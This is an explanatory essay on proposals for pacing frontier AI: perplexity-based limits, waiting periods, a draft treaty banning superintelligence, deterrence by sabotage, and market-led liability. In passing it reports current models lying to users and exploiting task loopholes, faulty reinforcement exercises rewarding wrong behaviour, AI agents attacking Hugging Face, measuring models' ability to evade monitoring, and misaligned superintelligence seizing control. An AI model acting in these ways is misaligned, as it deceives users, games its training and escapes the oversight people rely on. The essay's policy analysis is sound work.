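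Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks predicting text is very close to intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the other methods in modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of data. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models, which the company calls log-perplexities. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain fitted a trend to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).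 Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months.

The curve may be unreliable because OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample of its own code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions this view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts it.

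One clear advantage of loss over training compute is that it reflects improvements in method. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A compute limit set at that level would have missed them.

### Pachocki's limits and Kaplan's objections

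Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. He acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, do not show which dangerous things a model can do, and leave out progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

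Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He had three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for models whose loss and overall capability diverge.

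| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a reader can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their loss values.

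A limit on loss would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading private models behave the same way, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit could at most halve the pace. Companies under a limit would also have a strong incentive to put more money into reinforcement learning, and might gain more from it than the past trend suggests.

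Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but it remains as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite too. An auditor would notice that trick immediately. Subtler changes, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, might have an innocent purpose, in which case it is unclear whether they count as cheating.

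His remaining objection is that a cap might make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would turn to reinforcement learning, where a badly designed exercise can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues also raise the problem of overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused during a slowdown. Companies could keep inventing better training methods while the cap was in force. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, capability might jump most of the way back to the old trend. Thieves might also pass the new methods to someone who had never accepted the cap. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

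Kaplan's figures are a convincing argument against using loss alone, but a weak one against using it with other measures, which is what Pachocki proposes. Kaplan would prefer to keep loss and add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions address the gap that o3 exposes, but they require more judgement, as the wide range of METR's estimates shows. Larsen and colleagues still favour even a simple perplexity limit, because they think the time gained is worth having and that developers could fix the standard as its faults emerged.

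### The waiting period

A waiting period requires less measurement than a capability ceiling. Someone must still decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last, but after that only the elapsed time has to be checked. Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Parekh reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures, which include delaying its next model by at least six weeks, as experiments and not permanent commitments.

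Suppose, purely for illustration, that building each generation of models takes 30 days and requires help from the previous one.

| Waiting period | Days per generation | Generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | about 12 |
| 14 days | 44 | about 8 |
| 60 days | 90 | about 4 |
| 90 days | 120 | about 3 |

A waiting period matters more when each generation takes less time to build. If AI cut the building time to 5 days, developers could complete 73 generations a year with no wait, but fewer than 4 with a 90-day wait. If a generation took six months, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by only about 8%. A waiting period therefore hardly slows development that still depends mostly on people, but it could greatly slow runaway self-improvement, which is the danger that concerns Amodei.

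It limits the number of steps but not their size. A company could also carry on with its previous model during the wait and so lose less time than the table suggests. Or it could split a large advance across several models, none "significantly" more capable than the one before.

A waiting period would also need a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider how to define it for a different rule, a limit on the compute that companies use to improve their models. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would restrict safety work too. Their narrower definition counts doubtful cases as capability research, because missing an activity that speeds up AI is worse than including one that doesn't. It also ignores activities that use very little compute. That exemption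 makes sense for a compute limit but would be a serious loophole in a waiting period, since a new model might need only a short conversation to suggest a better way of training the next one.

### No number, enforcer or penalty

Constantin points out that OpenAI's text does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed it, or what would happen to those that did not. Downes concludes that Altman and Brockman are really saying "there are no limits".

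Anyone could already write a numerical limit. Larsen and colleagues consider a rule that, for at least a few months, companies train no model with a lower perplexity than today's best models. Pachocki's range of 0.70 to 0.68 suggests where a later limit might be set. Any figure would involve some guesswork. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

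The lack of an enforcer is a bigger problem because it undermines OpenAI's own argument. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. But a rule does not protect a cautious company that cannot tell whether its rivals are obeying it, and each company currently measures its own loss on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test. That body would also need skilled auditors who could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

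Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to do this, so Amodei's proposal complements OpenAI's. They could do it without publishing a company's secrets, but they would have to be free to say plainly that the company had broken the rule, and rivals and governments would have to believe them.

Amodei's outline goes further on penalties than OpenAI's, since testers could block a release or a training run, though they would need a law to give them that power. For now he relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may well work for practices that a recruit can see or read about. It is much less useful for enforcing a limit on loss or a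 14-day wait, because outsiders would not know if a company had cheated.

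## The case for prohibition by treaty and for deterrence between states

Amodei, Altman and Brockman would let companies keep building more capable AI, but more slowly. Two other groups want stronger measures. Supporters of a ban think nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Supporters of deterrence doubt that states will restrain themselves voluntarily, and expect them to stop one another with threats of sabotage.

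### The argument for a halt

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Another signatory wrote in a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, that prevention is the "common-sense response" to a risk of extinction.

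Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the demand into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They argue that the way developers train AI produces models whose goals nobody can read from the weights or replace with better ones. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to arrive before researchers solve this problem. If it were misaligned, it could take control away from people for good.

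In a 2023 survey of researchers from the leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. The comparison shows that large sacrifices could be worthwhile, but whether this treaty is worthwhile also depends on how much it would reduce the risk and what new dangers it might create, since it allows military strikes.

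Amodei also fears misaligned AI, but he hopes for an extra year or two of preparation, whereas Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but still be too short. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research itself, because early systems may be too weak, stronger ones would be dangerous to build, and people would have to trust the work of systems they did not yet know how to align. These are good reasons to design a treaty that can last for decades, though they don't prove that a halt must last that long. Leaders could still end it sooner.

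### The draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the draft's fifteen articles. In Article I, each member promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

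Article III puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and which other powers could join later. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Its director can change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

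Article IV limits training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

The ceiling is lower than the amount of computation used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and GPT-4 took more than 10^25. People could keep using these models, and the Technical Body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit operations instead.

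Articles V and VI cover chips. Within 120 days, each member must place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility declared to the Technical Body. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Members must update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.

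The figure of 16 fits the caps on training. At low numerical precision, an H100 performs up to about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at half their top speed, the cluster's rate is:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

At that rate, an undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. Ten hidden clusters could reach the prohibited level in about ten weeks if they could train one model together, which helps explain why Article VIII restricts research on decentralised training.

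Article VIII also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Without this rule, the caps would become less effective, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Research on applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Under Article IX, governments would punish prohibited research, and inspectors could interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

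Article VII provides for inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic to check how members use their chips. The Technical Body can also rerun a declared computation to see whether the result matches. Training requires faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables could block training while existing models stayed in service. Members switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify. Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence services, and each promises not to hide its AI work from the other's satellites.

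These arrangements have a serious gap. A challenge inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, and so does a finding under Article XI that a member has broken the agreement. As the draft stands, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory.

Either country could still act alone. Article XII lets any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and strikes on data centres. Unless time is short, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Article XII applies equally to countries that never joined and to those that have left. Article XV allows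 a member to withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large clusters.

The agreement has no end date. The Technical Body tests new models to see whether the limits need changing (Article XIII), and the Council can amend the agreement by consensus (Article XIV). Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse and proliferation are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. They leave the details open. Because amendments need consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other was ready to end it.

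The draft is weaker now than when it was written. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably could not help much to build superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Once models can automate AI research, inspectors also have to monitor how people use them, which is much harder. Models may already have reached that point, since METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If training stopped today, those models would still be running, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was using them to design better ones.

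### Other proposals for a ban

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, proposes a different limit. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and building powerful tools instead. *Chapter 8* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments prohibit a runaway to superintelligence but only manage the general AI that already exists.

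Aguirre emphasizes security features inside the chips, like those that make a stolen phone useless. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a licensed amount of computing. A regulator could then turn a model off by refusing to renew the licence. Scher and colleagues like this idea but think owners could probably bypass the security on current chips and that robust versions are two to five years away. They would therefore start with on-site inspectors.

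Aguirre's line has the advantage of still allowing useful tools. But developers can often turn a general model into an autonomous agent by adding ordinary software, so his ban would have to cover what people build around a model as well as how they train it.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligent AI before another "warning shot", as he argued in Time on 23 September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June, gives his reasons (Miotti, 2026). He believes that alignment research is falling far behind AI's abilities, and that even a scientist who solved alignment could not stop a less careful company from rushing ahead. He also thinks a ban is enforceable for now. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the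 Netherlands is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, and satellites can spot the data centres. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible.

Miotti has wanted a treaty since at least 2023, when he co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft moratorium that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. His current plan is milder than MIRI's on enforcement, and mentions export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone to build a technology that could overpower every government. The argument is convincing if nobody can control superintelligence, but a government that expects to control its own may disagree.

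On the day Miotti's September article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

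*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It also calls for the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

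That definition is the bill's main weakness. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Many current models arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of any system that met the definition. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by letting people keep existing models and limiting the training of new ones.

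### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory. They begin with rivalry between states, which they think voluntary pauses cannot end.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research. It might find hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or produce a missile defence good enough to stop a rival from striking back. They call such an advantage a "strategic monopoly". A state that pursued it would endanger every other state if it lost control of its AI, and could dominate its rivals if it kept control. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before either happens, perhaps by corrupting a training run or, in the extreme case, by bombing a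 data centre. A state that expects sabotage has much less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

The logic fits in a simple inequality. A rival gains from sabotage if

s × p × L > C

where s is the chance that the sabotage works, p is the chance that the project would otherwise end in dominance or loss of control, L is the rival's loss if that happens, and C is the cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. Suppose s is one half. If the rival puts p at 20%, sabotage pays when L is more than ten times C. If it puts p at 2%, L has to be more than a hundred times C. For deterrence to work, the state that is building the AI must also expect its rival to do this sum and decide to act.

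Terrorists are harder to deter than states, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from them through nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their model weights, and AI services would detect and block malicious use. The American government tried a blunt version of this in 2026, when it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Miotti reports that Anthropic had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos, a related, more powerful model.

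Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to become more competitive, for example by making AI chips at home and adopting AI in their armed forces. This is in tension with deterrence, because a rival could easily see chip factories and AI weapons as preparations to dominate, even if a country builds them for its own security.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Mutual assured destruction works by threatening retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone. Such a strike is closer to Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, or to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for their Protective Actions. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

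A rival could probably find large data centres. Scher and colleagues think one with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. It would be harder to learn what happens inside a data centre, because a company may serve customers and develop a successor model on the same chips, and a better training method may leave no trace that a satellite could detect. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could not say precisely how fast the company was improving its models, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

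It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but "destabilizing" AI projects look much like commercial ones until late in their development. If the two sides estimate p differently, one may attack a project that the other considers harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and signalling intent among the problems that must be solved for deterrence to work. MIRI's caps would set a much clearer line, since both sides can know the limit of 10^24 operations in advance, but some harmless projects would exceed it.

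Sabotage could also escalate. A training run might fail because of a cyberattack or an ordinary fault, and the developer may blame the wrong country. If covert sabotage failed, a rival that thought it had only weeks left might turn to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on a ladder of responses, make their data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities. These measures would reduce the danger of misunderstanding and the number of deaths. They would do less to restrain a government that understood the threat and decided to defend its data centres.

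The case for deterrence also barely covers rivals who advance at the same pace. Neither would obviously be seeking a monopoly, and both could keep advancing until one of them lost control. Wang seems worried about something similar. In November 2026 he wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*. Within hours, American lawmakers were quoting him in support of a ban.

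### The five questions

| Question | MIRI's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Training compute, chip clusters and research | Superintelligence and, for a time, other advanced AI | A state's bid for dominance |
| What triggers it? | Fixed numbers of operations and chips | Broadly human-level ability, or the ability to disempower humanity | A rival's judgement that a project is dangerous |
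| Who decides? | The United States and China, by consensus | Congress, then a federal department | Each state for itself |
| Who checks? | International inspectors and national intelligence services | The department | National intelligence services |
| What lifts it? | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards | New rules end the pause, but the ban is permanent | The threat fades if rivals can no longer carry it out |

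The treaty and deterrence proposals overlap more than they appear to. Since the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, MIRI's draft ultimately relies on each country's fear of what the other might do. MAIM needs an agreed line and a way to check whether states have crossed it, both of which a treaty could supply. MIRI expects that frightened states may attack AI projects with or without an agreement, and presents the draft partly as a way to give them other options first. That is a good argument for combining the two approaches, if the US and China would accept limits on themselves. MAIM requires less of them, but it leaves each government to judge its rival's intentions on its own.

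### International proposals in 2026

MIRI expects governments to adopt the draft in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify them.

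In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and his co-authors proposed a middle course between halting AI development and racing ahead with it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move toward superintelligence slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. This would require far more openness than companies now accept, but no government would have to give up superintelligence altogether.

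*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September technology executives urged the United Nations to act and world leaders there called for a slower pace and more coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls but said the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions".

National governments have been reluctant to go further. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). President Trump had resisted the AI companies' own calls for more oversight, according to Cappelletti. His position matters more than Britain's for any of these plans, because the United States would have to be one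 of the first two members of MIRI's agreement. Tracking chips within the United States is the easiest of MIRI's early steps for him to take, because it does not depend on China and would also help enforce existing US export controls.

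## The case for market-led development

Supporters of market-led development think companies should be free to build AI until somebody can point to a specific harm, rather than needing federal approval before they deploy advanced AI, as Sanders and Casar's bill would require. Many also want AI companies to pay for the damage they cause. Supporters of this approach have influenced American policy more than any other camp.

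### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls this approach "permissionless innovation". In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes it as "freedom as applied to technological innovation". A new product is legal by default, and anyone who wants to restrict it has to show why. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach because it requires a developer to show that a product is safe before selling it.

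R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* says Thierer would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and would use targeted laws against specific abuses. Much of the argument about AI is about whether it poses such a threat. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, dismisses an AI apocalypse as "highly speculative" in *Free to Prosper*, and would have Congress act only where existing laws have demonstrably fallen short. Amodei could reply that the attack on Hugging Face was concrete enough. Thierer's principle doesn't settle this disagreement, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who want limits, which is hard to meet when AI companies hold most of the evidence, as METR found at Anthropic.

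Thierer also worries about small companies. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he warned Congress against importing European rules and quoted the maxim that "paperwork favors the powerful", because large firms can afford the lawyers to handle it. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, in which they invest. This is a good objection to rules that cover everyone who builds or uses AI, but it is much weaker against Amodei's principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

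### What regulators cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority could collect it. A nurse, a farmer and a programmer each know things about their own work that an AI developer doesn't, and people will discover some valuable uses of AI only by trying it. Markets use this knowledge through trial and error. A product that helps people makes money and gets copied, while a useless one disappears. A regulator who has to decide in advance can only guess, and may never find out that a product it blocked would have been useful, because nobody got to try it.

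In the Washington Examiner, Londono, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* similarly argues that the fixed definitions and thresholds in state laws such as New York's RAISE Act will probably not suit future AI. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed some Claude models.

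Hayek's argument works better for the uses of AI than for its worst dangers. Knowledge of how a frontier model behaves in testing, or how much it is speeding up research, is concentrated in a few companies, and prices don't reveal it. For example, customers can't learn from the price of a subscription how likely the company's agents are to attack a stranger's computers. Economists call harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it an externality. Trial and error is also a workable approach only when society can survive the mistakes.

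### The claim that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen also makes a moral argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". On this view, if slowing AI delays a cure by a year, the people it would have saved in that year are victims of the delay.

Andreessen is right that caution can kill, though the number of lives at stake depends on what a limit would delay. A 90-day wait before a model helps to build its successor need not keep an existing diagnostic tool out of hospitals. He also leaves out the people whom a rushed release might kill. He shows that delay does harm, which any framework has to justify, but that harm could still be worth accepting.

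### From the Action Plan to the midterms

President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025. In July his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, with more than 90 proposals to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and win the race with other countries. In the plan, the administration encouraged open-weight models and told federal agencies to look for regulations that held AI back and to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome rules. But the plan also called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks and for ways to check the location of exported chips, so it was not purely market-led.

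The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1 in July 2025. RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) criticized the removal, citing more than 1,000 state bills that start-ups would have to follow. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A legislative framework in March 2026 proposed a single federal standard. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, preferred this to "50 competing regimes" but thought it left important gaps.

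This campaign could undermine the market-led case, because most American liability law is state law. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), law professor Gabriel Weil argued that the moratorium would replace accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". He was responding to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported the moratorium partly because he feared a patchwork of state liability rules. A moratorium can exempt ordinary liability law, but one that also blocks new liability rules would weaken the check that Sacks and others say makes regulation unnecessary.

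After the AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, the administration made liability central to its answer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for companies that warned of extinction (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said of the AI companies, "They can slow down any time they want to." According to Constantin, Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", though antitrust law might forbid such an agreement.

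The administration has sometimes intervened directly rather than leaving AI to markets and courts. When it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the "escalation of government intervention", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). In October, Trump's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). One attraction of general law is that firms can know the rules in advance, and threats like these remove that advantage.

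In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman argue that Sanders and Casar's bill would give the government unprecedented power over technology and speech. They also argue that Sanders's plans conflict, because he wants to fund public programmes from AI companies' profits while restricting the companies in ways that would shrink those profits. Some Democrats agree with part of the case for market-led development. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026) urged his party to address job losses without slowing AI, arguing that slower innovation would let China write the rules.

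In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the midterm elections, Londono (2026) notes that many members of the new Congress want heavier regulation but Trump can veto it. Londono hopes they will compromise on a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns. States may act before Congress does. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. It also reports that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a floor for AI legislation. A floor would normally let states pass stricter laws, which Marar and other critics of the patchwork of state laws want to prevent.

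### How markets are supposed to make AI safe

Supporters of market-led development expect safety to come from several kinds of pressure on AI companies.

1. Customer choice. A business that wants an AI agent compares the products on offer and avoids one that leaks data or deletes files. This gives developers a reason to fix faults that customers can see.

2. Reputation. A serious incident can cost a company future customers, investors and recruits. The penalty works only if people find out, and the company often knows first.

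3. Contracts. A bank can refuse to buy a model unless the developer promises a certain level of security, allows audits and agrees to pay for failures. Bargaining power matters a great deal here. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that frontier developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or repair the model.

4. Private standards. An industry agrees on tests, and an independent laboratory certifies products that pass. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical goods in this way since the 1890s. Once buyers and insurers ask for the certificate, a firm has to earn it to compete.

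5. Liability. A court makes the company pay the people it has harmed, including strangers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this as a direct financial incentive to look for risks and build protections before release.

6. Insurance. An insurer studies the company and charges more if it looks dangerous. The company then pays for the risk straight away, even if no lawsuit ever comes.

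Customer choice, reputation, contracts and standards mainly protect people who deal with the company. Hugging Face, for example, had not hired the agents that attacked it. Such a victim depends on liability, and on insurance to make sure there is money to pay damages.

American liability law is not ready to hold AI developers responsible for the harm their systems cause. Under the ordinary negligence rule, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a road accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably win, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. Eastland adds that few precedents exist for dividing the blame between the company that built an agent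 and the customer who instructed it. In October, Weil still thought the law needed to change before companies would answer for what their agents do (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).
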